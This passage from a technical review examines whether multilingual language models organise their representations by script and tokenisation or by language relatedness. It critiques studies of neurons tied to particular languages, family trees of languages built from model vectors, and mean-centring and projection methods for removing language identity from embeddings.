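
A classifier can identify the script with 93% accuracy even in a space where translations in different scripts are neighbours, because it needs only one direction that separates the scripts, while nearest neighbours depend on all directions. The accuracies show that the script is recoverable, but only the neighbour counts show that it organises the space, and only for XLM-R-XL. Wen-Yi and Mimno call their work descriptive and don't explain this difference between the two models, since the models also differ in architecture, training and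 data. Later layers can still align translations when the input embeddings cluster by script, as Libovický and colleagues' retrieval results for an XLM-R model show.

### How to find neurons and features tied to a language

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for this view in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They tested two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and looked at individual neurons instead of whole embeddings. Neurons are the thousands of intermediate numbers computed by the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token position separately. A neuron counts as active on a token if its value is above zero.

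To find the neurons associated with a language, they used a criterion that Tang and colleagues had introduced in 2024:

1. For each neuron, compute p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which it is active.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these shares over all neurons and languages as a threshold, and discard every neuron that doesn't exceed it in any language.
3. Divide each share by the sum of the neuron's shares, which gives q_k, and compute the entropy H = −Σ q_k ln q_k.
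4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Assign each one to every language in which its share exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and on 1% of tokens in each of three other languages. Then q is 0.93 for Hindi and 0.023 for each of the others, and the entropy is 0.33. A neuron equally active in all four languages has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Low entropy means that a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages.

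A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Verma and colleagues repeated their tests on the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's vector x from a few directions out of a large stock:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and z holds one number per direction, which sets how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt vector x̂. In the version for Llama 3.2 1B, x has 2,048 numbers and z has about 131,000, of which all but the 32 largest become zero. A feature is one of these directions, and it is active when its number in z is above zero. Because so few features are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

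Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) adapted the entropy criterion to features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. Verma and colleagues use a version in which a feature must be active in at least 98% of the sentences of some language and on at least 10% of its tokens. They use "unit" for both neurons and features.

### Hindi in Latin letters

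For the main test, Verma and colleagues took the same sentences in eleven languages from FLORES+, an extension of FLORES-200. They used a standard program, the ICU Transliterator, to romanise the sentences (rewrite them in Latin letters), making one version with accent marks and one without. They then ran the full selection procedure separately on the native-script, accented and unaccented texts, and compared the resulting sets of units by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either.

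In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between a language's native and romanised units was mostly below 0.3, for both neurons and features. The exception was Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero, even though both use that alphabet. Even the accented and unaccented versions had largely different units, although they share a language and a script and differ only in accents and hence in tokens. This suggests that the units follow tokens more closely than scripts.

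Different scripts produce different input embeddings, so the first layers are bound to differ, but Verma and colleagues point out that the separation continues far beyond those layers. The overlap of neurons peaked at only about 0.3, around the ninth of sixteen layers, and the overlap of features stayed low throughout.

Jaccard similarity makes the overlap look smaller than it is. If two sets have the same size, a value of 0.3 means that they share 46% of their members. Two random draws of 1% of all neurons would have an expected value of about 0.005. The proper baseline is somewhat higher, because the threshold removes many neurons beforehand. "Largely different" is a fair description of most of these results, but the overlap is far above chance.

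The near-zero overlap with English is also hard to interpret because, in the romanised run, the selection criterion discards neurons that respond to Latin letters as such. All eleven languages are in Latin letters in that run, so such a neuron is active in all of them and has a high entropy. Romanisation leaves English text unchanged, yet Verma and colleagues report English neurons that pass the selection only in the native-script run. Those neurons' response to English can't have changed, so the difference must come from the comparison with the other languages.

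### Shuffled words and typological features

Romanisation changes the tokens but keeps the word order. Verma and colleagues also tried the reverse, shuffling the words within each sentence and selecting the units again. The units selected for normal and shuffled text often had an overlap above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian. In Llama 3.2 1B, features overlapped less for several languages in Latin script, but neurons remained fairly stable.

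Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. If the program that shuffled the words split sentences at spaces, it would have left most sentences in these languages intact, and their high overlap would mean little. Korean and Russian are safer examples. The test rules out the possibility that most of these units depend on syntax, but it can't distinguish the script view from competing views, since a shuffled Hindi sentence is still in both Hindi and Devanagari.

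In the third test, Verma and colleagues checked whether the units carry information about typological features, which they took from lang2vec, a database that covers language families, syntax and phonology (the sounds of a language). For each unit and each typological feature, they fitted a regression that predicts the feature from the unit's average activity in a language, and tested it on languages left out of the fit. In Llama 3.2 1B, sparse features predicted family membership from the early layers on, but phonology mainly in the deepest ones. Units selected in both native and romanised text gave better predictions than those selected in only one. Neurons that survived shuffling did not give better predictions than those that didn't.

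These scores come from only eleven languages, so each of the five rounds of testing would test only two or three. Each unit's score is also its best over many features, which inflates all the scores. Comparisons between groups of units are safer because the inflation affects every group. The most robust comparison fits poorly with a strong script view, because it shows that information about language structure is concentrated in the units that persist when the script changes.

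### What happens when researchers change the neurons

A neuron can be associated with a language without affecting what the model does. Verma and colleagues therefore changed the values of selected neurons in all layers at once and measured perplexity. For the romanisation groups, they replaced the neurons' values in English with their averages in Hindi, and vice versa. For the shuffling groups, they set the values to zero. The table gives perplexity after the change divided by perplexity before it. Changing random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

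| Neurons changed | Llama 3.2 1B, English | Llama 3.2 1B, Hindi | Llama 3 8B, English | Llama 3 8B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected in native and romanised text | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Selected in native text only | 1.50 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 7.74 |
| Selected in normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 2.79 | 0.93 | 4.35 |
| Selected in normal text only | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The outputs show that the model had often stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English, which has a lower perplexity, so the 0.31 is not good evidence of improvement in Hindi. In the 8B model, the same change made perplexity almost eight times as high. Perplexity is a poor guide when the output can change language, so it is more useful to read the outputs. When Verma and colleagues switched off the neurons that survive shuffling, the smaller model started to mix scripts within a word. For example,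 it wrote "Lockwood" with a Devanagari first letter and the rest in Latin script. Switching off random neurons never had this effect.

According to the paper's abstract, generation is most sensitive to units "invariant to surface-form perturbations". In the Llama models, this is true of shuffling but not of romanisation. Neurons that are still selected after romanisation hardly matter there, and the paper's appendix concludes that the neurons tied to script matter most, which fits the rest of the Llama evidence better. The results for Gemma 2 2B fit that conclusion less well. Replacing the Hindi neurons still selected after romanisation more than doubled the model's perplexity, while replacing those selected only in native text lowered it to 0.68 of the original.

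### Units that are unlikely to be shared

The experiments establish that many language-associated units depend on script and tokens. They don't show whether the model as a whole does, because the entropy criterion selects units that respond to few languages. A neuron that responds to the concept of water in all eleven languages has high entropy, so the criterion removes it before the test. The rule for features is even stricter, requiring a feature to be active in 98% of a language's sentences. This excludes any feature for a particular meaning such as water, since most sentences aren't about water. In the additive model, the procedure would select units that carry the language offset and leave out those that carry the concept.

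The selected units are also a small part of the model. With slightly different settings, Andrylie and colleagues found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. These were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more of their fifteen languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.

The criterion can find units for a language that the model never learned. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied it to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian. Most of the language-specific neurons responded to Japanese, while English, French, German and Turkish had very few or none. ParsBERT can hardly have learned much Japanese, so these neurons probably respond to unfamiliar characters. The result supports the claim that such units reflect script, but it also makes them weak evidence of what a model has learned about a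 language.

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025), a larger survey, has the same ambiguity. It applied the criterion to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B. Swedish and Danish shared about three quarters of their neurons. Hindi, Chinese and Tibetan had more neurons of their own than the Latin-script languages did, and shared very few with those languages. The script view predicts this pattern, but language family could also explain it, because Swedish and Danish are closely related as well as written in the same script, and Hindi, Chinese and Tibetan differ from most of the sample in both script and family.

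Patching provides evidence about the rest of the embedding. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *RomanLens*, used the method of Dumas and colleagues on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They copied the vectors of a Hindi word into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a different, Malayalam word, and measured how likely the model was to give the Italian for the Hindi word instead. The probabilities were nearly identical whether the Hindi word had been in Devanagari or in Latin letters, and this also held on average across several Indian languages. This suggests that the model can use the meaning of simple words about equally well from either script. The test used only such words, in prompts with five worked examples, so it is weak evidence about whole sentences.

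Verma and colleagues tested the base version of the same model and found little overlap between native and romanised units. The two results are compatible if the units reflect script and the rest of the vector represents the concept. Verma and colleagues say that language-neutral components exist alongside the script-specific neurons, which is a narrower claim than the one in their title.

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, provide evidence that a model sets the script of its output separately and fairly late. When they replaced the values of five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B at every step with values from a run on Devanagari text, the model answered all 70 of their romanised Hindi prompts in Devanagari. Doing the same with five random heads had no effect. In another experiment, they added the average difference between the two scripts to the vectors in every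 layer, which also switched the script while largely preserving the content.

They also trained probes to tell sentences in their native script from romanised ones. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the late ones. The low early accuracy is odd, because the two versions of a sentence have almost no tokens in common, and Wen-Yi and Mimno could separate scripts in the input embeddings of other models. It may be due more to how the probe was trained than to what the early layers contain.

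### Whether the models know romanised text

The other main objection to the romanisation test is that its text may be unfamiliar to the models. A program romanises letter by letter according to fixed rules, while people who type Hindi or Urdu in Latin letters spell more loosely. Such a program also can't reliably restore the short vowels that Urdu normally leaves out. If the models have rarely seen text like this, different units may only show that it's unfamiliar. Saji and colleagues used another romaniser, made for Indian languages, which may partly explain why their results look so different.

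Verma and colleagues reply that larger models understand the romanised text but still use different units for it. They gave the models eight examples, had them translate both versions into English, and scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses another model's embeddings to compare a translation with a reference and gives closer matches higher scores.

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanised | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
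|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The reply works well for Russian and partly for Hindi. It fails for Urdu, Korean and Japanese, where even the larger models translate the romanised text badly. Verma and colleagues also mention Spanish, which scores the same in both versions, but romanising Spanish changes at most its accents.

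Average overlap between native and romanised units rose from about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. For sets of equal size, that is an increase from 20% to 40% of units in common. Verma and colleagues stress that 0.25 is still far below the roughly 0.60 they found after shuffling. But shuffling keeps nearly all the same tokens, so 0.60 is a very high standard for comparison. The overlap also grew as the models came to understand romanised text better, as we'd expect if unfamiliarity explains part of the gap. Comparing languages within one model would be a better test. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, Russian should have a much higher overlap than Korean.

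Romanised text doesn't seem to be inherently harder to learn from. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026), single-language models trained on romanised text from the start did only 0.5% to 1.3% worse on average than models trained on the native script. The fairest test of script would therefore use a language the model has often seen in two alphabets, such as Serbian, which uses both Cyrillic and Latin.

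## The view that tokenisation and language identity are part of what the model learned

"Artefact" usually means something that the measuring procedure adds to a result. The language offset and the effects of tokenisation don't fit that definition, because they are in the model's vectors before anyone measures them. The model's predictions also depend on them. On this view, a researcher who subtracts the offset or corrects for tokens removes part of what the model has learned.

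### Why a model needs to know the language

A model can't predict the next token well without knowing which language it is reading. The word *a* is an article in English but a preposition meaning "to" in Spanish, and different words follow it. In *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling*, Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023) trained small models on six languages with four tokenisers, one of which gave every language its own tokens, so English *a* and Spanish *a* were separate. They then trained probes on one language and tested them on another. Between languages in Latin script, separate tokens gave the best score for parts of speech (41.9 out of 100, against 38.3 to 40.8 with shared tokens), which they explain with the example of *a*. Separate tokens gave the worst scores for recognising names (48.6 against 55.4 to 59.9) and finding translations (28% against 41% to 44%), where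 identical strings help.

The tokeniser is also hard to separate from the rest of the model. In the base version of XLM-R, about 192 million of the 270 million parameters are in the input embedding table, and they would be useless with another tokeniser. The offset between two languages' means also affects output. Chang and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues, both pushed a model towards another language by adding this offset.

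### A family tree of 38 languages

Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026), in *Similarity All The Way Up*, make the most direct case for treating this structure as knowledge. They took 12 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, mT5, XLM and Pythia families and built a tree of 38 Indo-European languages from each model's vectors:

1. Run 7,500 web sentences per language through the model, and draw random directions in its vector space, three times as many as a vector has numbers.
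2. Give each direction c a weight of exp(cos(h, c)/0.1) for each token vector h, and scale the weights to add up to 1. The average over all tokens is the language's distribution at that layer.
3. Compare the distributions P and Q of two languages by their Jensen-Shannon divergence, ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if the two are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. Average it over the layers.
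4. Join the languages into a tree step by step, as Singh and colleagues did, using the average distance between the members of two groups.

The reference is a tree that Heggarty and colleagues published in 2023. They used judgements about which words for 170 concepts share an ancestor to estimate when languages split. Rakshit and colleagues score the match between the two trees in three ways. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the heights at which each pair of languages first joins in the two trees. The path kernel measures how closely the routes from the root to each language agree, and the subtree kernel counts branches that match exactly.

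XLM-R's tree separates the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages from one another. Slavic languages written in Cyrillic cluster separately from those written in the Latin alphabet. But the models group Hindi with Urdu, although Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu the Arabic script, and they put Persian next to the languages of northern India. In an additional test, Hebrew and Arabic formed their own group, and neither Urdu nor Persian moved towards it. XLM-R, multilingual BERT and a small Pythia model all pair Greek with Welsh, and Rakshit and colleagues can't explain why.

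On this view, relatedness between languages is the dominant signal and script only modifies it, so tokenisation is "a property of the LLM" rather than "a confound exogenous to the model".

### Two questions about the same tree

Rakshit and colleagues are right that any structure researchers can compute from a model's vectors is in the model, whatever its origin. Whether the model has learned something beyond its input format is a separate question. Everything in an embedding ultimately comes from the tokens, so a structure goes beyond the format if simply counting tokens or characters wouldn't produce it. When Rakshit and colleagues describe models as implicitly recovering the relations between languages, they are claiming that the models have learned a structure of this kind.

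The method makes this claim hard to assess, because the distances mostly measure language offsets. In a model with 768 numbers per vector, the cosine between a token vector and a random direction is typically about 0.04 away from zero. Dividing by 0.1 gives values of around ±0.4, where the exponential function is close to a straight line. Averaging a straight-line function over many tokens gives the same result as applying it to the average token. A language's distribution therefore depends almost entirely on the mean of its token vectors, each scaled to length 1. The divergence between two languages is roughly proportional to the squared distance between their means, so mean-centring would remove most of the tree.

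These means depend directly on token counts. Before the first layer, a language's mean is Σ p(v) e(v), where p(v) is the share of token v in its text and e(v) is the token's input embedding. If the embeddings are random high-dimensional vectors of length 1, they are nearly orthogonal, and the squared distance between the means of languages A and B is about Σ (p_A(v) − p_B(v))². Even an untrained network would therefore place two languages close together if they use the same tokens equally often. An untrained network with the same tokeniser is one null model, and a tree computed from token counts is another.

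### Trees from token and character counts

Character strings alone are enough to build a reasonable family tree of languages. In *Language Trees and Zipping* (2002), Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto built one with gzip, which compresses files by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. They attached a short text in one language to a long text in another and measured how much the compressed file grew. It grows less when the two languages share many strings. They recovered the Romance, Celtic, Germanic, Slavic and Baltic groups, among others, from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into more than 50 languages.

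In *The similarity metric*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2004) improved on this tree by using a different distance, but English still ended up among the Romance languages because of its many Latin-derived words. They converted the texts to plain ASCII before compressing them, so their tree is weak evidence about languages in different scripts.

Tokenisers give a similar but weaker result. Chelombitko, Hämäläinen and Komissarov (2026), in *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets*, trained a tokeniser for each language and compared the vocabularies of 49 languages in Latin script. The distance between vocabularies (one minus their Jaccard similarity) correlated at 0.33 with distance in a standard classification of languages. When they compared languages in Latin and Cyrillic scripts together, the languages clustered by script instead. The 0.33 isn't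 comparable with the scores of Rakshit and colleagues, because the two studies use different languages and references, and the vocabularies don't record how often each token occurs.

Limisiewicz and colleagues come closer to the missing baseline by applying the Jensen-Shannon divergence to token frequencies. With a byte-pair tokeniser for 20 languages, the divergence averaged 0.67 for pairs that share a script and 0.83 for pairs that don't. Hämmerl, Limisiewicz and colleagues (*Beyond Literal Token Overlap*, 2025) point out that this measure puts Hindi and Urdu far apart, even though transfer between them works well.

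The table sets out what one would expect from these results.

| Grouping in the models' trees | Expected from token counts? | Expected from relatedness? |
|---|---|---|
| Romance languages together | Yes | Yes |
| Cyrillic Slavic apart from Latin Slavic | Yes | No |
| Hindi with Urdu | No | Yes |
| Hebrew with Arabic, away from Urdu and Persian | No | Yes |
| Greek with Welsh | No | No |

The grouping of Hindi with Urdu and of Hebrew with Arabic is thus the best evidence that the models have inferred something. The Hindi and Urdu result is less secure than it looks, because most of the sample's languages that use neither the Latin nor the Cyrillic alphabet are Indo-Aryan, so a group of "all other scripts" would resemble a language family. The separate position of Hebrew and Arabic counts against this explanation, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis. Shared topics could also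 contribute, since the sentences aren't translations of each other and Hindi and Urdu websites cover many of the same people and events.

Other methods don't always put Hebrew closest to Arabic either. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) measured how much different languages activate the same neurons. It found that Arabic overlaps about as much with French (0.479) as with Hebrew (0.470), and much less with Swahili (0.161). The paper attributes such unexpected matches to the distribution of training data.

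A direct test, which would take little compute, is to build a tree from token counts instead of the models' vectors, using the same 7,500 sentences per language, and score it against the same reference. Rakshit and colleagues don't report this test. In Singh and colleagues' older comparison, token counts reproduced the tree from BERT's early layers but not the one from its later layers. This suggests that the models would score higher than token counts, though perhaps not by much. Rakshit and colleagues average over all layers, which mixes the two kinds of tree.

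### English-only models and early checkpoints

Two of their other comparisons do not clearly fill this gap. In the first, multilingual BERT and XLM-R matched the reference better than the English-centred BERT and RoBERTa on all three measures. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, but the multilingual models also have different tokenisers, with vocabularies drawn from about 100 languages. An English tokeniser cuts most Hindi or Greek text into very small pieces, which carry less information about how languages are related than whole words and endings do. A tree built from token counts might therefore improve just as much when the tokeniser changes.

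The second comparison follows two Pythia models through training. Their trees begin to match the reference by step 100, which Rakshit and colleagues explain by saying that networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. This timing implies that the match was weaker at the start, so training does contribute to it. However, each step covers about two million tokens, so at step 100 the models have seen less than a thousandth of their training text, most of which is English.

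Models first learn mainly how common each token is. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints, including Pythia's. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, saw the same order when they tested Pythia on random text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found an early single-token phase in four other models.

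These studies concern predictions, and Michaelov and colleagues tested only English words, so they don't prove that the early tree consists of token frequencies. But if it did, we would expect the tree to appear early. We would learn more from checking whether the match keeps improving after the models have moved beyond simple frequencies, and by how much it exceeds the match at step 0.

### What eight models can show

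Rakshit and colleagues also compared the trees with accuracy on XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Across eight models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the cophenetic correlation and 0.79 with the path kernel (p = 0.02 for both). Its rank correlation with the subtree kernel was 0.38 (p = 0.35). They infer that getting the broad groups right matters more than getting each language's exact neighbours right.

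Eight models are too few to support that inference. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.97, and the interval for the 0.38 from about −0.5 to 0.9, so the two could easily be equal. With three measures tested, p-values of 0.02 are also borderline.

A mixture of English-centred and multilingual models could produce such a correlation by itself. If four English-centred models took the bottom four places on both the tree measure and XNLI, and four multilingual models took the top four, the rank correlation would average 0.76 even if the order within each group were random. Multilingual training might improve both scores without the tree affecting performance. Hämmerl and colleagues found that the amount of training text in a language strongly predicts XNLI transfer from English, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 in three small models.

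### Directions between languages

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for language-family structure in the output vectors that newer models use to choose the next token. A model scores each possible token by the dot product of its final vector with that token's output vector. To get a direction from English to French, for example, Marinov and colleagues subtracted the English word's output vector from the French word's for each translated pair, then averaged the differences. They did this for all 28 pairs among four Germanic and four Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

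Marinov and colleagues compared two directions g and g′ by gᵀ Σ⁻¹ g′, where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This gives less weight to the dimensions along which tokens vary most. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages. The four languages of a family formed a tetrahedron roughly perpendicular to the direction for the family as a whole, which they interpret as a sign of hierarchy.

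The tetrahedron is weak evidence, however, because unrelated vectors would form one too. Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 are all the same distance apart. Their mean m has a squared length of ¼, and each vector v has a dot product of ¼ with m, so (v − m)·m = 0. The tetrahedron is therefore perpendicular to the mean, whatever the vectors represent. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling can make directions nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so they put more weight on the exceptions.

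Those exceptions do follow how closely the languages are related, but shared spelling could explain part of this. Spanish and Portuguese both write "house" as *casa*, and if *casa* is a single token, both languages use the same output vector. The directions involving German also overlap with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. Such overlaps are in the model and can affect its output, but the model could have them without having learned how the languages are related.

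Marinov and colleagues also added these directions to a model's final vector, which steadily raised the odds of words in the target language. This largely follows from how the model scores words, since adding a vector changes the log-odds between two tokens by the dot product of that vector with the difference between the tokens' output vectors. Adding the directions gave only limited control over longer generated text.

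## Whether subtracting a language's mean removes language identity and nothing else

Mean-centring subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every text in a language. It removes language identity cleanly only if all those embeddings have the same offset. Some researchers have proposed methods that don't rely on a shared offset, but these methods delete whole directions from the embeddings, along with any meaning encoded in those directions.

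### Subtraction and projection

For an embedding x in language l, with μ_l as that language's mean embedding, mean-centring computes

x − μ_l

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, delete the directions that dominate each language. They stack 10,000 sentence embeddings of a language into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors extend furthest from zero. With the top r directions as the columns of V_l, they compute

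x − V_l V_lᵀ x

The term V_l V_lᵀ x is the projection of x onto the directions in V_l. The method, called Language Information Removal (LIR), doesn't centre the embedding matrix before finding these directions, so the top one usually lies close to the direction of the language's mean.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, treat all languages together. Their method, LSAR, splits the mean vectors of L languages into a part that all of them share and the directions along which they differ, of which there are at most L − 1. With those directions as the columns of M, every embedding becomes

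x − M Mᵀ x

In the example of water and fire, language A adds (6, 0) to every meaning and language B adds (0, 6). Suppose both languages also have words for "hot", which contributes (1, −1), and "cold", which contributes (−1, 1). LIR then removes the direction (1, 0) from A and (0, 1) from B, while LSAR removes the direction (1, −1) from both.

| Word | Raw | Mean-centring | LIR | LSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
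| A-water | (7, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 4) |
| B-water | (1, 7) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (4, 4) |
| A-fire | (5, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 2) |
| B-fire | (−1, 5) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| A-hot | (7, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (3, 3) |
| B-hot | (1, 5) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (3, 3) |
| A-cold | (5, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |
| B-cold | (−1, 7) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (3, 3) |

Mean-centring recovers all four meanings, because subtracting the same vector from every text in a language leaves the differences between those texts unchanged. LSAR matches every word with its translation but makes "hot" and "cold" identical, because they differ only along the direction that separates the two languages. After LIR, "water" coincides with "cold" in A and with "hot" in B, and the vectors for the two words for water are at right angles. The languages are still easy to tell apart, because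 all of A's vectors lie on one axis and all of B's on the other.

Projection should remove less other information in real models, because one direction is half of a two-dimensional space but a tiny part of a 768-dimensional one. The example also favours subtraction by giving every word the same offset. If a word in A had an offset of only (3, 0), subtracting (6, 0) would leave it with an offset of (−3, 0), whereas projecting out (1, 0) would remove the offset whatever its size.

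Subtracting the same vector from two embeddings can make them more similar even when neither has a component along it. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares pairs of English paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3. In the early layers, the paraphrases had hardly any component along the embedding of their Spanish translation, so projecting it out changed little. Subtracting the Spanish embedding itself made them much more similar, because both then contained its negative. If x, y and t are perpendicular vectors of length 1, then x and y have a cosine of 0, but x − t and y − t have a cosine of 0.5. Subtracting a language mean that doesn't fit the texts can have the same effect.

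### Centring and projection in retrieval

Yang and colleagues tested LIR on a collection in which each question has eleven correct answers, one per language. For a version of multilingual BERT trained on pairs of questions and answers in the same language, removing one direction per language raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how highly the correct answers rank, from 23.3 to 45.2. But the score of another version, trained to match questions with answers in other languages, fell from 62.6 to 59.5 with one direction removed and to 56.5 with four removed, so that version's top directions evidently carried meaning.

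Xie and colleagues repeated the first of these tests and found that the methods scored similarly: 44.7 for centring, 44.3 for LIR and 45.9 for LSAR. The methods differed more on Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences with English translations. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose nearest vector belonged to the right translation, averaged over 36 languages.

| Model | Raw | Centring | LIR, 1 direction | LIR, 15 directions | LSAR |
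|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 37.5 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| XLM | 28.1 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| LaBSE | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.5 |

LaBSE was trained on translations, so it had little left to gain. For the other models, LSAR's advantage may come from a mismatch between the web pages Xie and colleagues used to compute the means and Tatoeba's short sentences. If the offset differs in size between the two, subtraction would remove too much or too little, whereas projection doesn't depend on the size. This could also explain why centring made XLM slightly worse.

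In *SHIFT*, the most recent comparison, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied search engines that look for documents in many languages. They embedded 533,000 English passages and their machine translations, and for each language computed v, the average difference between the translations' embeddings and the English ones. Their method subtracts αv from each document in that language, where α is a number up to 1, and leaves English queries unchanged. The table gives nDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the top 20 results, averaged over four collections.

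| Retrieval model | Raw | Centring | LIR | SHIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| Multilingual E5 | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.717 |

Jang and colleagues suggest that centring and LIR hurt BGE-M3 because its languages were already well aligned, so removing large components also removed meaning. For centring, the formulas suggest a different reason. BGE-M3 did best with SHIFT at α = 1, which turns a document z in language l into z − μ_l + μ_en. Centring turns the document into z − μ_l and the query q into q − μ_en. Both methods correct the gap between the languages equally, and they differ only in that SHIFT leaves the English mean in every vector. Correcting the gap slightly improved BGE-M3, so the loss must come from removing the English mean, which moves the origin from which cosine similarity measures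 angles.

Three of the four collections also favour methods that mix languages. Their correct answers are translations of one passage, so a search engine scores higher simply by returning results in more languages. On Chinese and Russian documents that were not translations of each other, SHIFT raised the average score of six models only from 0.473 to 0.484. Full correction can also be too strong. Multilingual E5 did best with α at 0.6, and when Jang and colleagues increased α for a single language, its documents began to displace relevant ones in other languages.

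In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 7B embedded a sentence closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its own translation in 36.2% of comparisons across 18 languages. They took 1,500 sentences in 15 languages, subtracted from each embedding the average over all translations of that sentence, and found the 14 strongest directions in what remained. Using projection to remove these directions in the upper layers while the model ran raised the Tatoeba score from 13 to 48 with a widely used prompt.

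Removal also raised the average score on tasks within a single language from 43.8 to 51.1. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a weaker influence of language identity. But all the texts in each of these tasks share a language, so removal must have done more than stop the model from favouring texts in the wrong one. The gain must come from removing something that all the texts shared, as when centring moves the origin, or from removing other variation along the 14 directions.

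### What gets into a mean

A language's mean also contains the average content of the texts it was computed from. In the additive model, it is the grand mean, plus the language offset, plus the average of the concepts in that corpus. If a Hindi corpus consists of news and a Swahili corpus of Bible translations, the difference between their means is partly a difference between news and scripture. Xie and colleagues similarly warn that means can mix meaning with language.

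Suppose that three quarters of the words in A's corpus mean "water" and one quarter mean "fire". The mean is then (6.5, 0.5) instead of (6, 0). Centring moves a word in A with a neutral meaning, (0, 0), to (−0.5, −0.5), which is the direction of "fire". Comparing it with words in B would then suggest a relation that doesn't exist.

Language means computed from parallel text all contain the same average content, so subtracting them does not remove differences in content between languages. Jang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use translations, and Mathewson used the same list of concepts in every language. However, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that translation also changes the tokens and the wording, so they call the difference between translations "language-associated variation" rather than pure language. The offset from parallel text includes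 any average effect of the script and the tokeniser.

A language's mean is noisy when estimated from few sentences. If σ² is the average squared distance of the language's embeddings from their true mean, a mean from n independent sentences has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Subtracting this mean adds the same error to every vector, which gives unrelated texts in the language an average cosine of about 1/(n + 1). This is about 0.05 with 20 sentences and negligible with 10,000. If researchers test on the same sentences they used to estimate the mean, the bias reverses and the average cosine is about −1/(n − 1). Yang and colleagues found that LIR hardly improved beyond 10,000 sentences per language, and that the source of the text made little difference.

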